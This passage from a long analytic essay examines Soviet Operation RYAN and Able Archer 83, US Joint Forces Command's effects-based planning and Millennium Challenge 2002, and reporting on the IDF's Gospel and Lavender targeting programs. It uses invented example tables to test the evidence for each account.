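| Fortnight | Signs on the list | Signs reported | Running score | Signs expected in ordinary times |
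|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 6 | 16 | 6 |

The score has risen from 2 to 16 and the latest report is three times as long as the first, but life in the city has not changed. An analyst who subtracted the expected number of signs from the reported number would get zero every time. To do that, Moscow would have needed to know how often each sign appeared in ordinary times.

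A sound estimate would also have required knowing how much more common each sign was before an attack than in ordinary times. Suppose blood drives take place in 20 per cent of ordinary fortnights and in 25 per cent of fortnights before an attack. By Bayes's rule, a report of one multiplies the odds of an attack by 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.25 to 1,000. If the president's staff move into a bunker in 1 per cent of ordinary fortnights but in 50 per cent of those before an attack, a report of the move multiplies the odds by 50. A list that gives the two signs equal weight obscures how much stronger the second is as evidence. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check their radars for missiles, but no instrument could show Moscow that Washington had not decided to attack.

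No published document shows the KGB adding up reports in this way. The 1990 review says that trivial stories entered the "data base", but not whether they changed the monthly score. The reports could have frightened officials in Moscow without affecting the computer model.

### Private doubts in East Berlin

The best documents on the operation come from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, which worked with the KGB on it. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents 233 translated pages, including a 1984 KGB catalogue of 292 warning signs, one of which concerned activity in the White House car park. The catalogue lists the signs under five headings: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

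Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive, thinks the full catalogue makes the operation look more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky published. The watchers had, for instance, identified the two aircraft from which the president could command a nuclear war. US intelligence also had a project to watch for signs of a Warsaw Pact attack, and a country that feared a surprise attack would have been careless not to look for such signs. But the catalogue did not solve the problem in the invented example. In the CIA study, Benjamin Fischer found no ranking or numerical weights in the lists, and no stated number of signs that would mean an attack was coming.

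Senior officers had noticed the danger of false alarms. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, that the signs needed revision, and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf added a note that analysts must constantly ask whether events amounted to a crisis. He also doubted the computer plans, writing that Soviet experience showed a danger of such plans "not getting implemented". These remarks are better evidence than Wolf's 1997 memoirs because he wrote them while the operation was expanding, when he had nothing to gain from mocking it.

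Wolf complied all the same. In February 1985 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, signed Order 1/85, which made early warning of a nuclear attack the "absolute priority" for the whole ministry and put Wolf in charge of planning it. Refusing would have meant defying both his minister and the KGB. Cooperation also brought rewards. The head of the KGB wrote to thank Mielke for "tangible results", and some of Wolf's officers believed that Mielke was using the operation to gain power. Superiors' wishes could influence what these officers reported, as they could for the American advisers in Vietnam who had felt pressure to report good news, although the officers were expected to look for bad news.

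After the order, the Stasi took more than a year to set up a centre for monitoring the signs, and Fischer suspects that officials were stalling while appearing busy. In 1986 Wolf's service reported that it was covering 226 of the 292 signs, or 77 per cent, "albeit in varying degrees". This figure did not show whether war had become more or less likely.

The files contradict Gordievsky on one point. He said that the operation began to wind down in mid-1984, but that July the KGB created a new division for it with 300 posts, 50 of which it had filled by the time Shapkin met Wolf. Both accounts may be partly right, because an organisation can keep expanding a programme after its staff have stopped believing in it. The KGB was still sending monthly reports in April 1989. One from September 1987 discussed the elimination of NATO's nuclear missiles under a heading about signs of a sudden nuclear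 attack.

### How close did 1983 come to war?

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was the last part of a series called Autumn Forge. The National Security Archive notes that the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe during the series, on 170 flights under radio silence. In Able Archer's script, Soviet forces invaded western Europe and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

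The Soviet reaction was unusual. According to the 1990 review, Soviet forces put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would use them, and flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. They also suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American attack and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It criticised two 1984 American intelligence estimates for confidently dismissing Soviet talk of war as propaganda.

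The board was more cautious about the exercise itself. It wrote that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" but that it was hard to tell how concerned they were. US intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation, which most analysts would have expected before a major attack. The board replied that a country planning to strike first, or afraid of provoking an attack, might keep its preparations small and secret. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because both visible preparations and their absence would count as evidence of fear.

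Jones argues that Soviet leaders were both exaggerating for effect and truly afraid. In June 1983 Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman four times about war through miscalculation. A CIA source in Czechoslovak intelligence, who had worked with the KGB on Operation RYAN, said that KGB officers were obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983. This supports Gordievsky's account of the mood in the KGB, but not of what happened during the exercise.

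Miles rejects the idea that the Able Archer exercise nearly started a war. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases, implying that the countdown to an attack might have begun. None of the documents he smuggled out connects Operation RYAN to the exercise, so the connection depends on his memory. Senior Soviet officials do not mention Able Archer in their memoirs. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, thought the most dangerous episode of the decade was the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner in September 1983. Miles adds that the historians who have used Warsaw Pact archives most are the most sceptical.

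Jones partly explains why the memoirs do not mention Able Archer. Soviet analysts knew the exercise as Autumn Forge. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later headed the Soviet General Staff, did not remember "Able Archer" but called Autumn Forge and another exercise in the series the most dangerous ones. This helps explain why officials did not recognise the name, but not why their memoirs do not describe a near-war under any name. The KGB's archives remain closed to most historians, so documents may yet settle the matter.

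The evidence for the main claims varies a great deal.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The KGB watched for signs of a nuclear attack from 1981 | KGB annual reports, Stasi files and several former KGB officers |
| The KGB had a list of 292 signs | KGB catalogue in the Stasi files |
| The model had 40,000 weighted elements and gave a score of 45 in 1984 | The 1990 review, from sources that censors removed |
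| London officers sent reports that they did not believe | Mainly Gordievsky |
| Soviet air units went on alert during the exercise | US intelligence records cited in the 1990 review |
| Moscow sent urgent telegrams about an alert at American bases | Gordievsky |

The computer's role is the least certain part of the episode. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021, War on the Rocks) disputes the analyst Steve Blank's claim that computer models brought the superpowers close to accidental nuclear war. In his longer study, Miles describes Operation RYAN as "nowhere near operational" in November 1983. According to the Stasi files, the KGB was still recruiting staff and looking for reliable computers in 1984, which supports his view of the network of watchers. The files are weaker evidence that the older model, which compared national power and may have been a separate program, was not operational.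 Fischer writes that the KGB used such a program in early 1981 to conclude that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, though he cites only a newspaper article.

If the model existed as the review describes, it probably confirmed fears that leaders already had. Andropov could see the American military build-up and the new missiles in West Germany without a computer. A 1988 American intelligence estimate said only that the model's results were possibly one factor in the KGB's sense of urgency.

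During the exercise, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned of the Soviet air alert and recommended that American forces not raise their readiness. The board thought this was the right decision but a lucky one, because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. It wanted analysts to give each explanation of Soviet behaviour a rough probability and then estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. This advice is sound even if Miles is right about 1983. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the other side takes an exercise for a real attack, removing the most alarming parts of the exercise is a small loss compared with the war it might prevent.

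## How a US command adopted and then dropped effects-based planning

In effects-based operations, a staff first decides how it wants an enemy to behave, then chooses the actions it expects to cause that behaviour. The idea drew heavily on the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. David Deptula, an Air Force officer who helped plan the campaign, later described how planners aimed to stop Iraq's air-defence centres from working rather than destroy them. A few bombs could drive the operators out of a centre, which left more aircraft for other targets.

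US Joint Forces Command, which developed and tested ways for the American services to fight together, made effects-based planning far more ambitious. From 2000 it experimented with a database meant to help staffs predict how a whole country would react to bombing, sanctions or diplomatic pressure. Cold War combat models had tried to predict only the fighting, and their results depended on assumptions that an office could choose to suit itself. In August 2008 the head of the command, Marine general James Mattis, ordered his staff to stop using effects-based planning.

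### How the database worked

The command's analysts began with system-of-systems analysis, which treats the enemy as a set of linked political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information systems. They looked for "nodes", the people, places and things on which a system depends, such as a port or a finance minister. In operational net assessment, they stored the nodes in a database and linked each one to an effect the commander might want, an action that could produce it, and the resources the action would need. They were also supposed to record side effects.

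U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004) gives the example of keeping a strait open to shipping. Planners restate this goal as enemy behaviour: "Red does not prevent shipping and friendly access". They then divide it into narrower effects, such as Red not mining the strait. Red's ports and airfields are nodes because Red could lay mines from them. Red's leader is also a node, because diplomats could pressure the leader by threatening Red's trade.

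Suppose Red is firing missiles at ships in the strait, and a planner suggests bombing the power station that supplies the missile force's headquarters. Two analysts estimate the chance that each step will work if the earlier ones worked. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted step | Basis for the estimate | Cautious analyst | Hopeful analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs disable the station's transformers | Weapon tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
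| The headquarters loses mains power | Map of the grid | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Its backup generators fail within two days | Guess about fuel and repairs | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The commander loses contact with the missile crews | Guess about other ways to send orders | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The crews stop firing | Guess about their orders and morale | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All five steps | The five estimates multiplied together | 0.06 | 0.31 |

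The analysts agree about the bombs and the grid, but one thinks the plan is five times as likely to work as the other does. Better engineering data would hardly help, because even if the first two steps were certain, the cautious analyst's estimate would rise only from 6 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The prediction becomes guesswork at the third step, which depends on what people inside the headquarters have prepared and how they will react. A database that links "power station" to "crews stop firing" does not show that the third step is much less predictable than the first two.

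Side effects vary just as much in how predictable they are. Engineers can work out that a hospital on the same grid will lose mains power, but not whether a neighbouring government will respond to the deaths there by closing its airfields to American aircraft.

An early trial showed that the method was also awkward to use. In December 2001 officers, retired officers and civilians spent five days planning with it, and 88 of them then filled in a survey. *Effects-Based Planning* (Kemple, Hutchins and colleagues, 2002) reports that, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.2 to the statement that the method helped to produce more complete courses of action, and 2.6 to the statement that staff updated the database in good time. The staff had developed only one course of action, and some participants wanted alternatives. One wrote that it is much easier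 to assess a smoking hole than an effect. These were opinions about an unfamiliar method, and no second staff planned the same operation the old way. But Joint Forces Command paid for the study, so the lukewarm results are unlikely to reflect hostility to the idea.

### The fleet that sank and came back

Congress had ordered the command to hold a large experiment on future warfare. The experiment, Millennium Challenge 2002, cost $250 million and ran from 24 July to 15 August. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations, in a mix of live manoeuvres and computer simulation. The command wanted to test whether a force with the new database and planning method could quickly defeat a capable enemy in 2007.

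Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, the forces of a rogue commander in the Gulf. Drawing on interviews with most of the senior people involved, Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that Van Riper had complained about the previous year's exercise, in which controllers ruled that Blue had destroyed 21 buried missiles even though Blue did not know where they were. The command promised him a fair contest this time. General William Kernan, then head of the command, said publicly that Red could win.

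Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack no matter what he did, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats packed with explosives rammed Blue's fleet. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. He had good reason to, because paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Stopping the experiment would have wasted the live training and left most of the command's ideas untested. But the controllers also changed the record of the battle. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, wrote that they ruled that only four ships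 had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He said they worked out the losses by starting from the fewest ships Blue needed to carry on.

The controllers then restricted what Red could do. They forbade it to shoot at the aircraft carrying Blue's troops and made it put air defences in the open where Blue could destroy them. They twice refused to let it use chemical weapons. From 29 July the exercise's director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper gave up command. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find the character Van Riper had played, so from 5 August the controllers scripted the character's location every day until his planned death on the 9th.

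### What did the exercise test?

Kernan answered Van Riper's criticisms at a Pentagon press conference, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were a contest. He said that if Red had contaminated a landing zone in a real war, Blue would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the exercise didn't have the time or space for that. He added that Van Riper had chosen not to know about the deadlines the controllers had to meet.

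Kernan thought the sinking of the fleet was partly an accident of the simulation. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon, but the live ships had to use training lanes close to the shore, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match them. Staff had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report partly answers this. A retired naval officer who had assessed the damage for Red reassessed it after learning that a fault had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by those missiles, only one more ship survived. But he did not correct for the fleet's position, so the losses are poor evidence of how many ships the Navy would have lost in a war.

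The attack is better evidence about the database, because Blue's staff did not anticipate it. Van Riper quoted a mid-July assessment that Red's aircraft seemed to be training to hit a major American ship at the same time as surface-launched missiles. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, was watching both sides. He said of operational net assessment that "obviously, it failed", and that Bell had sensed the danger when his staff had not. Cash also regretted that the command had promoted it as a "know-all, see-all tool". He had reason to defend the database, so his admission is more persuasive than Van Riper's criticism.

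Red's communications exposed a similar weakness. Van Riper sent his most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights to direct aircraft without radio. The database already described Red's methods, but staff working for the controllers still assumed that if Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. An analyst of the power station could make the same mistake at the fourth step in the table, even with the right information in the database.

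Kernan insisted that the command had not decided the result in advance. Yet the command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that controllers had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", so Van Riper was right on this point. He was a known sceptic who wanted to expose flaws in the new ideas, but his own report was more measured than his remarks to the press. In it he rated how much each restriction was likely to have affected the assessment, and he called several of the effects minor. The public could not check this for two decades, because his report stayed secret until 2024. Nate Jones, the researcher who studied the Soviet war scare, had asked for its release eleven years earlier, as he recounts in The Spokesman-Review (2024).

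Kernan told reporters in September 2002 that effects-based operations "ain't ready yet" and the tools for operational net assessment did not exist. By November the command had nevertheless asked the Pentagon to adopt operational net assessment, and a panel of senior officers endorsed the proposal in December 2003. In its 2004 pamphlet, U.S. Joint Forces Command cited favourable survey answers from participants and wrote that the database had contributed to Blue's success. But the controllers had guaranteed that success, so it was not evidence that the database worked. The command also acknowledged in the pamphlet that building one database could take up to a year and needed help from government agencies that the Pentagon did not control.

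The command had existed only since 1999 and its main product was new ideas, so it had an obvious interest in preserving this one. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) wrote in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson had served on the exercise's own red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan as an enemy would, and Dilegge on a separate Defense Department red team that supported the exercise.

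### Mattis's order

On 14 August 2008 Mattis announced that the command would "no longer use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, operational net assessment and system-of-systems analysis. *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* listed nine objections. Most concern false precision, the burden on staffs, or the use of methods that suit machines but not people, who can change their minds.

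Mattis's objection to false precision is sound for the later steps of a prediction, and Millennium Challenge supports it. But he went too far in writing that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome of an action", since engineers can often predict what will happen to a power grid. Every plan also depends on some forecast of the enemy's response, including plans based on the clear statements of a commander's intent that Mattis preferred. An officer who bombs the power station on instinct makes the same five guesses without writing them down. Enthoven defended systems analysis on similar grounds in the 1960s, and his argument applies here as long as the staff labels its guesses as guesses.

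Mattis also complained that the method required ever larger staffs and led headquarters to seek so much information that decisions slowed. He offered no figures, but the year needed to build a database and the complaints in the 2001 survey support him. This objection is weaker now because language models can do much of the reading and sorting that such a database needs, as they did for the brigade in Louisiana. However, they can't determine whether Red's crews will obey an order to stop firing.

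Mattis accepted that effects-based thinking had helped with closed systems such as power grids, roads and railways, where analysts can measure results, and he kept the study of nodes for targeting. But a single plan can extend beyond a closed system, for example from a power station to the commander it supplies. Mattis could have told planners to mark where their evidence ran out, but he banned the effects-based vocabulary instead.

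His historical evidence is weaker. He blamed the method for much of Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, when some Israeli officers believed that air strikes on critical systems could paralyse the enemy. He acknowledged that the failure had other causes, and the Israeli doctrine differed from his command's database. He also argued that precision bombing alone had been ineffective in Kosovo in 1999. Yet Serbia withdrew its forces after 78 days of bombing, without a NATO ground invasion, although Russian pressure and the threat of an invasion may have contributed.

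### The airmen's reply

Supporters of air power replied that Mattis had attacked a caricature. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that the original idea had never required perfect intelligence or stifled initiative, and that people had applied it badly. This is fair to the planners of 1991, who needed to know only whether a few bombs would empty a building, but less fair to Mattis, because his own command had built the elaborate version he described and Cash had admitted to overselling it.

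The airmen's best evidence was the Gulf War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* reported their view that bombing Iraq's army in 1991 had probably saved thousands of American soldiers and Marines. They also thought an effects-based approach could have helped prevent the disaster after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by making planners state the outcome they wanted and the resources it would take. The first claim supports air power more than it supports any planning method, since bombing weakens an army however it is planned. The second is plausible, but the 1991 campaign shows that planners can state an effect clearly and still not achieve it. According to the official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners wanted crews to spare the generator halls of Iraq's power stations so that repairs after the war would be quick, but crews hit many of them.

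Service rivalry probably influenced Mattis's order. He credited his nine objections to the Army, the Marine Corps and "other observers". He also criticised precision bombing for neglecting ground manoeuvre, an issue separate from whether a database can predict behaviour. Six months later he told an audience that the United States would not win without "a lot of troops on the ground", which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009) interpreted as a criticism of airmen. The magazine is not neutral, since the Air Force Association publishes it.

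Rivalry does not explain the whole decision. Kernan and Cash were Army generals, but they had staked their command's reputation on the method and still reported its main faults six years before Mattis banned it. The evidence available in 2002 justified dropping operational net assessment as a guide to how an enemy would behave, but not giving up the simpler habit of asking what a strike is meant to achieve. Loyalty to ground forces may help explain why Mattis's order covered both, though no known private document establishes his motives.

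The order applied only to his own command. The Air Force later drafted a doctrine manual that strongly endorsed "the effects-based approach to operations", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*.

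## Target production in the Israeli military

The Gospel and Lavender are programs that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical targets. Lavender, according to officers who used it, rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The Israeli programs were meant to supply more targets than analysts could find by hand, whereas US Joint Forces Command had built its database to find the few "nodes" on which an enemy depended.

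Most of the public evidence about the programs concerns the war that began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 250 on 7 October 2023. The IDF confirms that both programs exist but disputes much of what officers have said about them. Nearly all of those officers spoke anonymously, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. No independent body has published an audit of either program.

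### From data to a proposed target

Much of what is known about the Gospel comes from *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and more than a dozen interviews. The Gospel gives analysts the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other military sites. It combines the results of hundreds of smaller programs that search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite and drone images, and social media posts. One searches satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas uses to hide the digging when it buries a rocket. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

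*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reports that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar traits in most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score.

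Some of these traits are weak evidence in wartime. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people also change phones and move house because they are fleeing. Such behaviour may have become weaker evidence just as the IDF began to rely on it most. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the IDF's tools partly through material the military had put online, apparently by mistake, but could not establish exactly which data Lavender used.

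Before anyone acts on a proposed target, intelligence analysts are supposed to vet it first, which means checking that the information behind it is accurate. Before the war, they had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then reviewed it before it entered the "target bank", the IDF's list of approved targets. Before a strike, a commander also had to weigh the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians.

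### The target factory

Yossi Sariel, who took command of the signals intelligence Unit 8200 in February 2021, wanted to speed up target production. In a book published under a pen name, he called people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Under his leadership the unit divided much of its intelligence work among what commanders called "AI factories", based in a new targets centre at Nevatim Airbase. It hired engineers, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom colleagues considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, double the share a decade earlier.

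Israeli officers promoted the results with figures for output.

| Period | Number of targets | What the figure counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new system | 50 a year | Targets that analysts produced | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff |
| May 2021 | 100 in a day | Targets that the new system produced | Kochavi |
| May 2021, over 11 days | 450 | Targets hit with the help of data science | A commander in Unit 8200 |
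| 7 October to 2 November 2023 | 12,000 | Targets bombed with the Gospel's help | IDF |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | All targets attacked | IDF |

Kochavi's comparison suggests that target production rose 730-fold, but it doesn't show that attacks rose as much. At 100 a day, the system would have produced 1,100 targets during the 11 days of fighting in 2021, more than twice the 450 that the IDF said it had hit with the help of data science. Attacks still rose steeply. In the first five weeks of the 2023 war, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets, or about 429 a day. Ben Daniel (2026) notes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the five-week total was more than twice that of the entire 51-day war of 2014.

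None of these figures measures whether the targets were worth attacking. A rocket launcher and the home of a junior Hamas member each count as one target. One of Abraham's sources called the junior members "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. Counting targets has the same weakness as counting enemy dead in Vietnam, since officers can raise the total by accepting less important targets or weaker evidence.

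Some officers had doubts about the new tools before the war. According to The Washington Post, an internal audit found that some Arabic-language programs misinterpreted slang. Hamas members often used the word for "watermelon" to mean a bomb, but the software could not distinguish the two meanings. Senior commanders also received reports that did not show whether a finding came from a person or a program. These objections are prudent because they concern defects that the IDF could check and fix.

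Two former senior commanders partly blamed the focus on AI for Israel's failure to foresee the 7 October attack. An analyst who had found Hamas's plan for the attack could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. This is evidence of a bad chain of command, but only indirect evidence against the software. Former commanders may also have had a reason to blame Sariel's reforms for a failure that embarrassed the whole intelligence service.

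### What six officers told +972

Abraham based his article on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. They said that the IDF decided after 7 October to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home. It had previously treated only senior commanders this way. Analysts did not know who most of the junior members were, so the IDF turned to Lavender, which at its peak marked 37,000 people.

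About two weeks into the war, analysts checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that 90 per cent of the people it had marked belonged to Hamas. The officers said the IDF then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person went home.

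B. also said that superiors shouted at officers to "bring us more targets", and that the IDF lowered the required score on days when too few people met it. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought that such a serious decision should have been made at a higher level.

If B. is right about the scores, the 10 per cent error rate can't apply to the whole campaign. To take an invented example, suppose that 100 people in a district score 90 or more, and 90 of them are militants. Another 150 score 80 to 89, of whom 75 are militants, and 300 score 70 to 79, of whom 90 are militants.

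| Lowest score accepted | People marked | Militants | People marked in error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 80 | 250 | 165 | 85 | 34% |
| 70 | 550 | 255 | 295 | 54% |

With the same software, an officer who lowers the minimum score from 90 to 70 gets more than five times as many targets, but more than half of them are mistakes. The original test was accurate for the people it covered, but the IDF would have had to test a new sample to know the error rate at 70.

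A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the training data counted civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as militants. That would make the program more likely to mark civilians with similar phone records. Checking that a target was male would not catch such a mistake, or one caused by a militant giving his phone to his brother.

B. gave the best defence of relying on Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, and a program would at least score everyone in the same way. But the people who set the minimum score were under the same pressure as the soldiers, and if they set it recklessly, the program would still apply it consistently.

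### The IDF's denial

The IDF told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. It also said commanders assessed the expected civilian harm for each target individually. In June 2024, it said publicly that the Gospel only directed analysts towards possible targets and did not order strikes.

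The statement about prediction is hard to reconcile with what an IDF officer had said before the controversy. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and had used the system in 2021. He did not name Lavender, but he was describing prediction, and he had no motive to embarrass the IDF by exaggerating. He also stressed that people made the final decisions, which agrees with the IDF's account.

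The IDF's denial is harder to test where it concerns human checks. The IDF cited its rules, while Abraham's sources described what officers did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules or commanders relaxed them. The legal analysis *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) noted that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the IDF had used AI more for speed than accuracy, but said nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

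### How long did officers spend on each target?

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how American cadets respond to computer advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) wrote that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They added that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. Their only source for this is the Washington Post's investigation.

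That investigation partly supports them. It found that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the target factory, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. But it also reported that the IDF had cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender result from two to one. One person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming Lavender's results. The article therefore contradicts the idea that every review took seconds, but it makes B.'s account of some reviews more plausible. B. also said that a separate check of expected civilian harm followed his 20 seconds, so he did not claim that the whole decision was that quick.

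The number of strikes does not show whether soldiers vetted each target. Suppose all 300 soldiers vetted targets for eight hours a day, a total of 2,400 hours. At five hours per target, they could vet 480 a day, enough for the average of 429 attacks a day. At that rate, vetting all 37,000 people on Lavender's list would take about 77 days.

| Time spent on each person | Time for 300 soldiers to vet 37,000 people |
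|---|---|
| 5 hours | 77 working days |
| 3 minutes | About 6 hours |
| 20 seconds | About 41 minutes |

A careful review required commanders either to attack fewer people or to take more than a few weeks to use the whole list.

This supports the second part of the footnote, that commanders' rules mattered more than the software. Kahn and colleagues also point out that over-reliance on a program is usually human error unless an organisation's procedures tell people to follow it uncritically. Abraham's sources described such procedures. If they are right, "automation bias" is a poor name for what happened, because an officer who accepts a score under orders may not trust it.

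The IDF has also used stricter rules with similar technology. Hindustan Times' *Inside Israel's High-Tech Campaign to Kill or Capture Every Oct. 7 Attacker* describes a task force that uses facial recognition, phone intercepts and location data to find people who took part in the attack. Officials said the task force requires at least two pieces of evidence before marking someone for death. It took nearly two years to find one man who had driven a tractor through the border fence. No outside party has audited the task force's accuracy either.

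### The limits on civilian deaths

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the IDF allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The sources said the IDF sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level target.

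The limit of 20 civilians is now much better supported than the 20-second review. The New York Times reported it in December 2024. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), an investigation traced it to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The investigators examined dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The IDF acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. It is still disputed whether officers made that judgement or treated the threshold as permission.

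Estimates of civilian harm could also be poor. A soldier told the Washington Post that his unit used software to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided that number by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a green light appeared and the proposal could go to a commander.

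In a hypothetical district of 4,000 residents, 800 connected phones would indicate that 20 per cent of residents remained, giving a green light. But if half the people still there were children without phones or adults with flat batteries, the true figure would be 1,600 people, or 40 per cent. A district average also can't show whether a particular building is full.

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, in which 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the bombing. Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) reports that some of them described the destruction of neighbourhoods where the IDF thought up to 25 per cent of residents remained. This matches the threshold in the soldier's account. *NAZA review*, which Formosa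 Deportiva reprinted from the Guardian, reports that one witness mentioned a permitted error rate of 15 per cent for identifying targets.

The film adds witnesses but is not an independent check on the 2024 article, since Abraham reported both. Its most serious numerical claim is that the IDF approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians for one target. The IDF denies ever planning or approving a strike with anything like that toll. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that only one witness makes the claim, that the 24 witnesses mostly discuss different subjects, and that the directors did not ask the IDF to respond before release. The first objection is strong by Abraham's own standard, since he said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wanted at least three sources for a claim that rested only on testimony.

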